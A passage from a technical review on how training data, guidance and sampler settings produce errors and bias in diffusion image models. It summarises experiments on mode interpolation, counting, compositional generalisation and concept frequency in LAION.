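Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, derive an exact formula for the guided pictures in a similar setting. Guidance exaggerates each group's features and favours pictures like the one the model would draw from a starting canvas with no static. The pictures can therefore become lopsided even when the data are split almost evenly. Under the formula, this effect is limited, so some variety survives even very strong guidance. In tests on prompts whose pictures split almost evenly, for example between subjects facing left and right, the balance shifted in the predicted direction.

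Pfrommer and colleagues assume that every group has the same spread as the whole dataset, which they call unrealistic. They also assume a perfectly trained network. Still, the bias they describe could affect systems that generate images without guidance, because developers often train a faster network to imitate a guided one, and the faster network inherits the bias.

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) found in *How I Met Your Bias* that changing other sampler settings could also move one trained model's output from below the dataset's level of bias to above it. They suggest that sampling with a very large number of steps comes closest to showing what the model has learned. A fair test of the perfect-copy prediction would therefore need both *w* = 0 and a very large number of steps.

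### Blends between groups

The proportions of the training data cannot explain a hand with six fingers. If every hand in the data has five, a model that reproduced the training distribution exactly would never draw a sixth. Sampling from the tilted density wouldn't produce one either, because that density is zero for any image with zero probability under the prompt.

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, attribute such pictures to blending between separate groups of training examples. They call this mode interpolation, a mode being a region where examples cluster. Consider examples that all lie at −*m* or +*m* on a line, half at each. For a noisy value *x* with noise variance *s²*, the best estimate of the clean value is

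*m · tanh(m·x / s²)*

When the noise is strong, this curve rises gently. As the noise fades, it becomes almost a step from −*m* to +*m* at the midpoint. A neural network tends to learn a smoother curve, so a value near the midpoint can stay there, where there is no training data.

Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, then drew 100 million samples. Some samples were blends that fell between the clusters. Blends became rarer as the amount of training data, the number of sampling steps or the distance between clusters increased. In a two-dimensional grid of 25 clusters, they appeared only between nearest neighbours. They disappeared when the team replaced the learned score with the true one, which is good evidence that smoothing in the learned score caused them in this setting.

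They then trained a model on pictures with three columns, which could hold a triangle, a square and a pentagon respectively, each with a probability of one half. No training picture had two of the same shape, but about 5% of the model's pictures did. The blending occurred in the network's internal representation, not as half-squares in the pixels. In that representation, pictures with two squares lay between those with a square near the top and those with a square near the bottom.

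A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands against a plain white background also drew hands with extra or missing fingers. This counts against the idea that models fail at hands only because web photographs show them small or half hidden. The link to blending is weaker here than for the clusters, since nobody knows the true score for hands. Aithal and colleagues rely on the analogy with the shapes and on a shared symptom: the network's prediction of the finished picture keeps changing late in the process. Filtering out pictures with this symptom removed 80% of the malformed hands and kept 81% of the good ones.

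Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, argue that smoothing is not the only cause. They prove that, even with the exact score, a DDIM sample can get stuck near the midpoint between two clusters, while DDPM's fresh noise can move it away. With the same trained network and 25 clusters, DDPM produced far fewer blends. But they note that, under mild conditions, both samplers have the same distribution at every noise level. If the score, the starting noise and the steps were all exact, both samplers would leave almost no samples at the midpoint, because the data has almost none there. The proof explains how an individual sample gets stuck, but the large difference in practice probably also requires an imperfect score. The sampler therefore seems to add to the smoothing explanation rather than replace it.

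*Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) reduced such errors with a method that makes the learned score change more sharply, which supports the smoothing account. It leaves a systematic understanding of these errors in natural images as an open problem. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that some blends are wanted, such as combinations of attributes that the training data lacks, so removing all blending would also remove useful results. A model's ability to generate a red school bus when its training data has none may be closely related to the fault that adds a second square. Experiments with held-out combinations measure how far that ability extends.

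### Parts that fit locally but not as a whole

Kamb and Ganguli explain extra limbs differently. They reason that if a perfectly trained model can only reproduce its training pictures, anything original must come from imperfect learning. They study convolutional networks, which process a picture through small windows, and identify two restrictions that keep these networks from learning the ideal score. The estimate for a pixel depends only on nearby pixels (locality), and the network applies the same rule everywhere in the picture (equivariance).

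The best score under these restrictions has an exact formula. It resembles the ideal score, except that each small patch is pulled separately towards patches from the training pictures, so different parts of a picture can follow different training pictures. Suppose the training set holds one all-black and one all-white image, and the patches are 3 pixels wide. A model with the ideal score produces only those two images, while the restricted model produces a huge number of black-and-white patterns in which every pixel matches the majority colour of the patch around it.

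As a trained network draws a picture, its window shrinks to less than about 5 pixels in the late steps. One side of a pair of trousers then develops without information about how many legs exist elsewhere. Models trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, drew three-legged trousers and three-armed tops, and the formula produced the same errors from the same starting noise. Across four datasets of small pictures, the median *r²* between the formula's pictures and those of the best-matching network ranged from 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match.

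This test is much more exact than those applied to most theories in the field, but it covers only small networks without text prompts. Many image models also use attention, which connects distant parts of a picture. For a network with attention, the median *r²* fell to 0.77, which is still well above the 0.48 for a formula that only copies training pictures. Attention often seemed to form a coherent object from the patchwork.

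According to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), Lukoianov and colleagues showed in 2025 that this locality can come from the data. In most photographs, a pixel's colour predicts the colours of its neighbours much better than those of distant pixels, so even a simple statistical filter fitted to such data relies mainly on nearby pixels. For aligned faces, the best filter also uses distant pixels, because the eyes and mouth are always in the same places. Invisible edits to the training pictures changed which pixels a network relied on. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) also treats correlations in the data as the main source of locality, and alters them by hiding parts of the training pictures.

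If that is right, the training data could contribute to a third trouser leg in a generated image even when all the trousers in the data have two legs. Searching the data for three-legged trousers would not reveal this, because the relevant property is the correlation between distant pixels.

### Predictions that an experiment could refute

A model that copies its training data should reproduce the data's skew. If 70% of the engineers in the training pictures are men and the captions are all identical, then 1,000 images generated with no guidance and many sampling steps would be between about 67% and 73% male in 19 out of 20 trials, with the variation due to chance. A share of 80% across repeated trials would mean that the network itself had enlarged the skew.

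**Guidance.** One test would train three models on data in which 70% of engineers are men, varying the other pictures so that men make up 50%, 70% or 80% of the whole dataset. At guidance weight *w* = 2, the tilted density predicts that about 93%, 70% and 44% of generated engineers, respectively, will be men. Real samplers may not match these figures, but the share of men should still fall from the first model to the third. If guidance raised the share of men in all three, the formula would be wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size. Jin and colleagues' account can be tested without retraining. If it is right, strong guidance in only the late steps should make the men look more alike without reducing the number of women.

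If models draw rare subjects badly because those subjects compete with common ones within the network, then adding guitar pictures to a training set with a fixed number of lute pictures should make the generated lutes worse as their share of the data falls, given the same network and number of training steps. A larger network trained for longer should recover much of the loss. If the quality of the lutes depended only on the number of lute pictures, competition would not be the explanation.

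**Malformed objects.** The accounts of Aithal and colleagues and of Kamb and Ganguli can both be true, but they imply different remedies for three-legged trousers. More pictures of ordinary trousers should help if smoothing between groups causes the extra legs. If locality causes them, they should persist until the network can connect distant parts of the picture in the late steps. Invisible edits that strengthen long-range correlations in the training pictures would show whether the locality comes from the data or from the network's design. The edits should reduce the number of extra legs in the first case and make little difference in the second.

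## Experiments that control the training data

Researchers can test how training data affects a model's pictures by experimenting on small models. They draw the training pictures with a program, so they know exactly what the data contains. Then they change one feature of the data, train a second model in the same way, and compare the two models' pictures. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model, for example by removing half of the pictures of male engineers from its training data and retraining it.

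Two models trained on the same data still differ, because each training run starts from random weights and goes through the pictures in a random order. A number called the training seed determines both. Researchers can attribute a change in errors to a change in the data only if the change in errors is larger than the differences between models trained on the same data with different seeds. They also need a judge model that is almost never wrong, which is easier to build for pictures of plain shapes than for photographs.

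An experiment that controls the training data can show that a gap or skew is enough to cause an error in the model tested. It doesn't establish on its own that the same flaw causes the same error in GPT Image, because that depends on how similar the two models and their training data are.

### Rare numbers and crowded scenes

*When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that Stable Diffusion 3 is more accurate at drawing the numbers of objects that appear more often in captions in LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. The rarer numbers tend to be larger, though, and a picture of nine dogs is also more crowded than a picture of one, so the lower accuracy could come from rarity in the data, from crowding, or from both.

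To separate them, Jeong and colleagues built MOSAIC, a generator of simple 3D scenes seen from above. Each scene contains a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours; a brown sphere and a second sphere in one of ten directions from it; or between one and ten identical spheres. They trained two types of network, with about 90 million parameters each, on between 2,000 and 100,000 pictures. The models received a code for what to draw, such as "count = 7", instead of a sentence. In some runs every value was equally common, and in others the frequencies followed a skew modelled on LAION, so that the largest dataset had 22,550 pictures of one sphere and 3,000 of ten. The models generated pictures without guidance, which rules out guidance as a source of error.

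Skew made little difference. Colours and directions came out right more than 90% of the time at every dataset size, with or without skew. Counting accuracy, however, varied with dataset size. Models trained on 2,000 pictures counted almost perfectly, but largely by reproducing training pictures. Accuracy dropped sharply at 10,000 and 50,000 pictures, which were too many to memorise but too few to learn from, and recovered at 100,000. With 10,000 pictures spread evenly over the ten numbers, a model drew one sphere correctly every time but ten spheres only 44% of the time, so models can fail on large numbers even when those numbers are not rare in the training data.

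Two changes to the scenes point to crowding as a major cause. When Jeong and colleagues added objects to the colour and direction scenes, up to a total of ten, accuracy after training on 10,000 pictures also fell, though less than for counting. When they confined each sphere to its own sector of a circle, counting improved greatly. In the same comparison with cars on textured backgrounds, a model trained on 10,000 pictures drew the right number of cars 70% of the time if the cars in the training pictures were placed freely, and 99% of the time if they followed the fixed layout.

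Longer training made the models trained on 10,000 pictures worse at counting. After 2,000 training steps, most of the pictures they generated had the right number of spheres. After 20,000 steps, many had too few, although the spheres looked just as sharp and the training error had kept falling. The training error has no separate term for the number of objects, so a model can lower it by improving other parts of the picture while getting worse at counting.

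The finding about skew applies less widely than the one about crowding. The most common number was only 7.5 times as frequent as the rarest, which still made up 3% of the data. On the web, images of dogs probably outnumber images of any regional lute by many thousands to one, and MOSAIC doesn't test skew that extreme.

### Requests outside the training range

The training data in MOSAIC's counting test contained every number the models had to draw, but Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) left some numbers out in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*. Their Visual Generative Lab trains small models, most with about 22 million parameters, on simple pictures 64 pixels wide. In each experiment, the pictures vary in one property, such as the number of circles, the size or position of a circle, or the rotation of an arrow.

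The models filled in values between the ones they had seen. After training on circles with whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels, they were 96.8% accurate at drawing circles with radii halfway between those values. Accuracy fell to 51.5% for radii outside that range. The models could draw circles with radii up to about 4 pixels larger than the largest in the data and about 2 pixels smaller than the smallest.

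The counting models were trained on images of two to seven circles and drew those numbers perfectly. When asked for zero, one, eight or nine, they drew the right number 52.5% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 34.5 points across three training seeds. One model failed on every new number except zero. Another was usually right for one, eight and nine, but drew between one and three circles when asked for none. The standard error of the 52.5% average is about 20 points, so the estimate is very rough and comparisons between designs are uncertain. A U-Net, a different type of network, averaged 79.6% on the same numbers, but the 27-point difference could easily be chance.

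Rotation shows the role of chance more clearly, because Sethi and colleagues trained ten models on the same arrows. The data covered every whole degree from 45° to 315°, and all ten models drew those angles accurately. On the missing angles, four were still accurate to within 2° on average, three were off by 8° to 15°, and three broke down near 0°, the angle furthest from the data. One of those three drew X-shaped blobs there instead of arrows. The gap in the data made these failures possible, but the training seed determined which models failed. A tester couldn't have predicted which ones would fail from their performance on familiar angles.

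When the team raised the number of training pictures from 10,000 to 80,000 without widening the range, accuracy outside that range stayed about the same for all four properties.

### A grid of seen and unseen pairs

Training data can also lack a combination, such as the red school bus. To test whether models can combine familiar parts, researchers list all possible pairs in a grid and withhold some from training. One of MOSAIC's grids pairs ten colours with ten numbers of spheres. In the version below, the training data contains the 50 pairs marked ● and none of the 50 marked ○.

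| Spheres | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow | Purple | Orange | Cyan | Grey | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| 2 | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| 3 | ● | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ● | ● |
| 4 | ● | ● | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ● |
| 5 | ● | ● | ● | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● |
| 6 | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ |
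| 7 | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ |
| 8 | ○ | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ |
| 9 | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ○ | ○ |
| 10 | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ○ |

The training data includes red spheres in groups of two to six, and groups of seven spheres in green, blue, yellow, purple and orange, but no groups of seven red spheres. The largest dataset has about 2,000 pictures for each pair of colour and number it includes. If the model has learned colour and number as separate properties, it should be able to combine "red" and "seven" when asked for seven red spheres, but if it has learned 50 separate kinds of picture, none of them is of seven red spheres.

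Jeong and colleagues withheld between none and eight of the grid's ten diagonals (the version above withholds five). The more pairs they withheld, the worse the models did on the withheld pairs. More training pictures helped but did not close the gap. With half the pairs missing, wrong colours tended to be similar to the right ones, such as red or blue for purple, and wrong numbers were usually off by one. Wrong directions showed no clear pattern. The team concludes that models can recombine colours most easily, numbers less easily and directions least easily.

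The layout of the grid may exaggerate that ranking. Numbers and directions have a natural order, and withholding diagonals removes neighbouring values together. In the grid above, no training image has more than six red spheres, so a prompt for seven also tests whether the model can go beyond the range in its training data. This does not happen when both properties are colours. Withholding pairs at random would make the comparison fairer.

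Sethi and colleagues used the Visual Generative Lab, whose pairs were chosen at random, to test whether a fixed number of pictures is better spread over many colour-shape pairs or concentrated on a few. They trained models on 8, 16 or 24 of the 32 possible pairs of eight colours and four shapes, with 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 pictures in total. Accuracy on the withheld pairs rose with the number of pairs in training, but did not rise consistently with the number of pictures per pair. Models trained on 24 pairs with about 200 pictures each did better than models trained on 8 pairs with almost 1,900 each. With 10,000 pictures in total, the models trained on 24 pairs drew every withheld pair correctly.

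Further runs with other numbers of shapes and colours suggest that accuracy on the withheld pairs depended on how many colours each shape appeared in during training. Accuracy was about 40% when each shape appeared in two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four colours, and 100% with six or more. On this evidence, a developer who wanted a model to produce red school buses would gain more from adding pictures of buses in other colours than from adding more yellow ones.

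Pairs of shapes and numbers were an exception. Even with 75% of these pairs in the data, the models drew the right shape in only 10% of the pictures for withheld pairs and the right number in 46%. The objects touched and merged in most of these pictures, which partly explains the low scores.

### Who is on top

In a picture of a mug on a bowl, it also matters which object is where. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, propose two measures of how well a dataset covers such relations. Completeness is the share of concepts that appear at least once in a given position:

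*completeness(p) = concepts seen in position p / all concepts*

Balance measures how evenly each concept is spread over the positions:

*balance(c) = −Σ q_p · log q_p / log M*

Here *q_p* is the share of concept *c*'s pictures in which *c* is in position *p*, and *M* is the number of positions. If mugs are on top in half of their pictures and at the bottom in the other half, their balance is 1. It falls to 0.47 if they are on top in 90% of their pictures, and to 0 if they are always on top. Chang and colleagues average both measures over the dataset.

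Each measure has two versions, one for positions in the picture (top and bottom) and one for positions in the sentence (subject and object). The two can differ because "a mug is on top of a bowl" and "a bowl is at the bottom of a mug" describe the same picture with different subjects. A dataset can therefore show mugs at both the top and the bottom while its captions always make the mug the subject.

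The team trained models on pictures of two stacked icons, using between 30 and 90 different icons, and tested them on new pairs. When some icons never appeared in one of the positions, the models never became fully accurate on new pairs, and their accuracy stayed below 50% when there were few icons. Imbalance in the pictures also reduced accuracy, mainly when there were few icons. Incomplete or unbalanced captions mostly delayed learning without preventing it. With complete and balanced data, the models eventually drew every new pair correctly.

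The share of all possible pairs that appeared in the data predicted success poorly, and some datasets with fewer pairs gave much better results. This can be reconciled with the finding of Sethi and colleagues that coverage matters most. In the Visual Generative Lab, raising the share of pairs also gave each shape more colours to appear in, whereas Chang and colleagues could add pairs without ever showing some icons on top. In both studies, the models improved when each concept appeared in more kinds of setting.

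Results for photographs are weaker. Chang and colleagues used 308 photographs, each showing two of 15 household objects side by side, and trained models on subsets that covered about half of the possible pairs. Accuracy on new pairs was 49% for the complete and balanced subset and 19% for the least complete one. But a complete, moderately balanced subset reached only 10%, the lowest of all, so the trend isn't smooth. The most common error, in 42% of the pictures that the team sorted by type, was drawing the right two objects in the wrong order.

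### Not learned, or not reachable by prompt

When a prompt fails, the model may be unable to draw the requested picture, or it may be able to draw it from a different input. Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025), in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, tested for the second possibility with a technique called steering. They froze a trained model's weights and used example pictures of the target to search for a list of numbers that would make the model draw it when added to the encoded prompt. If steering succeeds, the model must already have been able to draw the target, because its weights have not changed. They also tried adding such a list in the middle of the network, which worked less reliably.

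Their pictures show one coloured shape partly hidden behind another, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". The balanced dataset has 1,000 pictures for each of 54 combinations. Prompting models trained on it worked more than 90% of the time. The team then damaged the data in three ways.

**Scarcity.** The researchers gradually removed pictures with, for example, a red shape at the back, replacing them with others to keep the total constant. Accuracy declined slowly until such pictures made up about 1% of the data (roughly 540 pictures), then collapsed. Once none were left, the model failed completely on prompts for a red triangle behind a green square, even though it had seen red shapes in front. Steering still had moderate success, working more than half the time when the missing concept was square front shapes.

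**Tied concepts.** In another dataset, the back shape was blue if and only if it was a circle. Prompts could not separate the two concepts, but steering often could. After the team added a modest number of blue shapes that weren't circles, prompts could soon produce blue without a circle. The addition also seemed to help somewhat with circles in other colours, although the team had added none.

**Missing caption details.** When the training captions omitted the colour of the back shape, the models chose that colour more or less at random, regardless of the prompt. Average accuracy fell below 30% when the captions named fewer than two of the four properties. Steering improved accuracy only modestly. The models could still draw red triangles by chance, but they had not learned to draw them on request.

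So failed prompts can have different remedies. A snowman that always comes with a carrot nose resembles the tied concepts, and better control of the model might be enough to remove the nose. If the captions never described a property, rewriting them and retraining is the more likely remedy. Steering is limited as a diagnostic tool because the search needs pictures of what the training data lacked. A successful search shows that the model can draw the target without changes to its weights, but not that any prompt would produce it.

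The 1% threshold fits MOSAIC's result, where the rarest number made up 3% of the data and skew hardly mattered. But it can't be a general rule, because 1% of the English captions in LAION-5B is 23 million, and Stable Diffusion draws many things that are far rarer than that. The absolute number of examples may be what matters. In this experiment the number and the share fell together, so the results don't show which caused the collapse. A test would hold the number of red back shapes at 540 and add other pictures until those shapes made up well under 1% of the data.

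The team found the same three patterns with photographs of faces from the CelebA dataset, using gender and hats as the concepts.

### One trained model, several levels of bias

The experiments so far treat a trained model as having one fixed tendency to err. Roos and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed how it generates pictures. They measured bias as the share of generated pictures in which a property appears with the one it usually accompanies in the training data. For example, they trained models on handwritten digits in which 90% of the pictures of each digit had a particular background colour, so a model that matched the data perfectly would score 0.9.

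In tests with two digits, models using weak guidance and few sampling steps produced the digits' usual colours less often than those colours appeared in the data. Strong guidance made the models produce them more often than in the data, amplifying the bias without any change to the data or the weights.

With all ten digits, very strong guidance could also have the opposite effect. Nines mostly had a grey background in the training data, but under strong guidance their backgrounds stopped coming out grey. Roos and colleagues explain that grey is in the middle of the colour range, close to the average of the whole dataset, and that guidance pushes pictures away from that average.

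Bias also depended on the number of sampling steps. Images were less biased than the data with few steps and more biased with many, but in the digit models this happened only if the sampler added fresh noise at each step. The noise affected the bias only in the middle of the process, because the background colour was not yet determined at the start and was already fixed near the end. Samplers with and without added noise would agree if every estimate and step were exact, so the difference comes from errors made by the network or the sampler. Bias measured at a single setting is therefore not a reliable measure of a model's bias overall.

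Roos and colleagues then gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". A filter removed pictures without one clearly visible face, and a judge model classified the person in each remaining picture as male or not. As the number of steps increased, the male share rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell from about one in 20 to one in 77. Picture quality, as scored by a model trained on human preferences, levelled off early while the male share kept rising. A user who adds steps as a precaution may therefore get fewer women without getting better pictures.

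This result shows that an auditor who reports a share of men should also report the sampler, the number of steps and the guidance. It doesn't show bias amplification, because the team didn't know the share of men among comparable pictures of lawyers in LAION. That share is hard to measure because the captions used in training differ from short prompts.

The baseline is unclear for another of the datasets, BFFHQ, which contains photographs of faces. Most of the people labelled "young" in it are women, and most of those labelled "old" are men. Roos and colleagues give the share that fits this pattern as 95% in their description of the data and in one graph, but as 99.5% in two other graphs. A model that scored 97% would have amplified the bias if the correct share is 95%, but reduced it if the correct share is 99.5%. They may have used two versions of the dataset, but they describe only one.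 The discrepancy doesn't affect the observation that bias rises with guidance and with the number of steps, because that observation is based on comparing a model only with itself. The digits are better evidence for the claim that a model can be either more or less biased than its dataset.

### Training on generated pictures

Generated pictures now end up on the web and can get into later training sets. If a model shows too many male engineers, its pictures could make the next dataset more skewed, and the next model more skewed still. For example, suppose 70% of the engineers in the original pictures are men, guidance raises this to 93% in the generated ones, and half of the next dataset's engineers are generated. Men would then make up about 82% of the engineers in that dataset, and the next model could raise the share further.

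Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, tested the idea on OpenCLIP, which matches pictures with text, and on models that write captions, rather than on text-to-image models. They had Stable Diffusion 1.5 generate a new picture for each caption in two datasets of captioned photographs, COCO and the much larger CC3M. They then replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the photographs with generated pictures and trained the models on the resulting datasets.

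Bias didn't rise consistently as the share of generated pictures grew. On CC3M, OpenCLIP was better from the start at finding the right picture for a caption for some groups of people than for others. The gap between men and women then narrowed, the gap between age groups widened, and the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same. About half of the OpenCLIP results showed no clear trend. One of the two captioning models wrote captions that revealed more about a person's skin tone, and its score rose from 1.1 to 3.1. The other model's score ended where it had started.

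Chen and colleagues suggest two explanations. The original photographs were already so unbalanced that adding generated ones with a similar imbalance may have changed little. In the part of CC3M that had demographic labels, 3,166 pictures showed people with lighter skin and 318 showed people with darker skin. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also tended to blur faces when it drew several people, which could keep a model from learning anything about gender or age from them. If blurring explains the narrower gender gap, the same experiment might turn out worse with pictures from newer image generators, which have largely overcome this defect.

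The study covers a single round of retraining, so it can't show whether a small effect would build up over several. It also doesn't measure how this kind of training affects the pictures a text-to-image model produces. Testing this would require generating a dataset with a known skew, training a new model on a mixture of old and generated pictures, and repeating the cycle several times, once with guidance and once without.

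### From coloured shapes to released models

The models in the controlled experiments have between about 9 million and 500 million parameters, while large commercial systems probably have many billions. Size alone may not explain the failures. In MOSAIC, smaller and larger versions of the network had the same trouble counting when trained on moderate amounts of data. In the Visual Generative Lab, a model with 306 million parameters was no better than the standard one at drawing circles outside the trained sizes. But abilities missing at 300 million parameters could still appear at a much larger scale.

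Language makes a bigger difference. Most models in MOSAIC and the Visual Generative Lab received codes or numbers, which specify the request more precisely than a caption does. In a test with only one training seed, Sethi and colleagues replaced the numbers with encoded sentences. The model still drew the trained sizes perfectly, but its accuracy on sizes between them dropped from 96.8% to 13.3%. In MOSAIC, however, encoded sentences slightly improved the results. This may be because MOSAIC asked for numbers and colours that the model had already seen described, while Sethi and colleagues asked for sizes between those described in training. The encoder places 12 and 13 at separate points, but a picture model can't easily infer from those points what 12.5 should look like.

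Faults in the software can also resemble faults in the data. Chang and colleagues report that their first experiments failed unexpectedly because their network, like most open-source diffusion software at the time, received no explicit information about each patch's position in the picture. Adding that information solved the problem. They also found that encodings from CLIP, which many released models use to encode prompts, did not reliably indicate which noun was the subject and which the object, while encodings from T5, another text encoder, did. A commercial model might therefore put the bowl on top of the mug even if its training data were perfectly balanced.

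Another limitation is that the pictures are simple. Researchers can change one property of a plain sphere and leave everything else alone, but in web data, faults occur together. A rare instrument, for example, appears in few pictures, most of them with vague captions and many showing the same few musicians. Researchers can learn little from controlled experiments about how such faults combine, and the numerical thresholds they find are unlikely to apply to web data.

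Jeong and colleagues moved closer to realistic models by continuing the training of Stable Diffusion 3 on 1,500 realistic pictures with captions about either number or position. The model became better at placing objects and worse at counting them, as the results from small models would suggest. The decline in counting doesn't show that the original training lacked enough examples, because a short course of extra training on few pictures can damage an ability that a model already has.

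Sethi and colleagues tested eight openly released models directly, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2 klein, a small 2026 model from Black Forest Labs. The prompts asked for red circles on a white background with a given number, position or size, or for a red arrow pointing in a given direction. FLUX.2 klein had the best results for three of the four properties:

| Property | What the prompts asked for | FLUX.2 klein | Next best model |
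|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 to 10 circles | 58% | 49% |
| Position | One of nine areas of the picture | 89% | 61% |
| Direction | One of eight compass directions | 74% | 36% |

None of the eight models drew circles of the requested size more often than chance. The prompts gave diameters from 10% to 90% of the picture's width, and a circle counted as correct if its diameter was within 25% of the target. In every model, the circles' diameter grew by less than a tenth of a percentage point for each point added to the requested diameter.

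Sethi and colleagues did not examine the training data of the eight models, which also differ in text encoder, architecture and model size, so their study can't establish why the scores for object size are low. A gap in the data may be the cause, since captions on the web rarely state how much of a picture an object fills, and the small models show that such a gap could have this effect. FLUX.2 klein's lead in position and direction could come from better captions, a better encoder or both.

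## Matching errors to counts in real training data

Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION, an open dataset, so researchers can count how often a concept occurs in it, have the model draw that concept, and check whether error rates vary with the counts. Unlike in the experiments with coloured shapes, they can't change the training data. A rare concept may also be hard to draw, badly captioned or unfamiliar to the text encoder, and the counts alone don't show whether rarity or one of these other problems caused the errors.

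### Counting a concept

Concepts are easiest to count in captions. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) indexed the captions of several large datasets. Their software reduced each word to its dictionary form, so that "dogs" counted as "dog", and listed the captions containing each word. For names of more than one word, such as "Irish wolfhound", they counted the captions that contained all the words.

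Such counts can be too high, because a caption may name something that the picture doesn't show, and words like "watch" and "bear" have several meanings. They can also be too low, because few people mention the chairs in a team photograph. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) notes that its caption counts for LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller LAION dataset, measure how often people mention a concept, not how likely they are to mention it when it is visible. Captions name colours and foods more often than mental states, but the counts can't show whether mental states are rarer in the pictures or people just describe them less.

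Udandarao and colleagues counted concepts in the pictures themselves with RAM++, an image-tagging model. They gave it short descriptions of the concepts, written by GPT-4, and accepted a tag only if its probability was at least 0.7. This strict threshold keeps out false matches but misses some pictures that do contain the concept. Their main count includes only pairs in which both the caption and the picture contain the concept.

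Concept counts from captions and from pictures can differ a lot. In LAION-400M, 5% of pairs had no concept in common between caption and picture. The share was 14% in LAION-Aesthetics, a selection of attractive pictures, and 36% in YFCC-15M, which comes from the photo site Flickr, where captions often describe the occasion instead of the scene. The team checked 200 pairs by hand from LAION-400M and from YFCC-15M and got similar results, 7% and 40.5%. One shared concept is enough for a pair to count as matched, so captions can be incomplete even where the share is low.

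A word search isn't enough to find quantities and positions in captions, because the "5" in "iPhone 5", for example, isn't a quantity. To compare Stable Diffusion 3's counting accuracy with its data, Jeong and colleagues took 5% of the LAION-2B captions that contained a number word and had a language model keep only the numbers that referred to physical objects. A similar search for positions found "in front of" more than ten times as often as "left of" or "right of". These counts show that the data is skewed, but in the team's controlled scenes, crowding mattered more than skew.

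### What a hundred pictures are worth

Udandarao and colleagues collected 4,029 concepts from 27 tests: 17 that involve classifying pictures, two that involve matching pictures with captions, and eight that involve generating pictures. They compared how often each concept appeared in training data with the results of ten CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models. The text-to-image models had between 0.4 and 4.3 billion parameters. For these models, they took the counts from LAION-Aesthetics and used four pictures per prompt.

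On average, scores rose in a straight line each time the count grew tenfold:

*score = a + b · log₁₀(n)*

Here *n* is the number of training pairs that contain the concept, and *a* and *b* depend on the model and the test. Consider a regional lute with 100 pictures:

| Pictures of the lute | Pictures added | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 0.3*b* |
| 1,000 | 900 | *b* |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 2*b* |
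| 100,000 | 99,900 | 3*b* |

The same hundred extra pictures would raise the score of a guitar with 100,000 pictures by only 0.0004*b*, so new pictures help most for concepts that have few. Enlarging the whole dataset is a poor way to help the lute, because giving every concept ten times as many pictures raises every score by *b* and leaves the lute just as far behind the guitar. The gap can't stay the same forever, because scores have a maximum and common concepts will reach it first.

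To give a sense of the size of *b*, a small CLIP model trained on LAION-400M recognised 51% of test pictures for concepts with 10 to 100 training pairs, 56% for those with 100 to 1,000, and 65% for those with 1,000 to 10,000. These recognition figures may not apply to image generation. The model also recognised 47% of pictures of concepts with a count of zero, about the same as for counts between one and ten, so the strict counting method had probably missed many examples.

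### Can the scores be trusted?

The main results for text-to-image models use an automatic aesthetic score, which estimates how attractive a picture is. An attractive picture of a guitar would score well even if the prompt was for a lute. Udandarao and colleagues also used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its prompt and found similar trends. But CLIP recognises rare concepts less reliably, so it could give a low score to a correct picture of a rare concept such as a lute.

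CLIP also has trouble with rare combinations of common things. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how much more often two words share a caption in LAION-400M than they would by chance:

*PMI = log [P(both words) / (P(first word) × P(second word))]*

A low PMI means that two objects rarely occur together, even if each is common. Qu and Xie generated pictures of 200,000 pairs and tested whether CLIP could identify one object in each pair. Accuracy rose with PMI (*r* = 0.97) and was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5% of pairs than for the bottom 5%. Some of this gap could come from mistakes in the generated pictures. However, when they pasted small pictures of other objects into real photographs, accuracy still rose with PMI (*r* = 0.75), with a gap of 10 points. A CLIP-based score might therefore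 penalise a correct picture of an unusual scene. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) adapts Udandarao and colleagues' counting method and reports that pretraining frequencies also predict how well CLIP handles object combinations missing from its training data.

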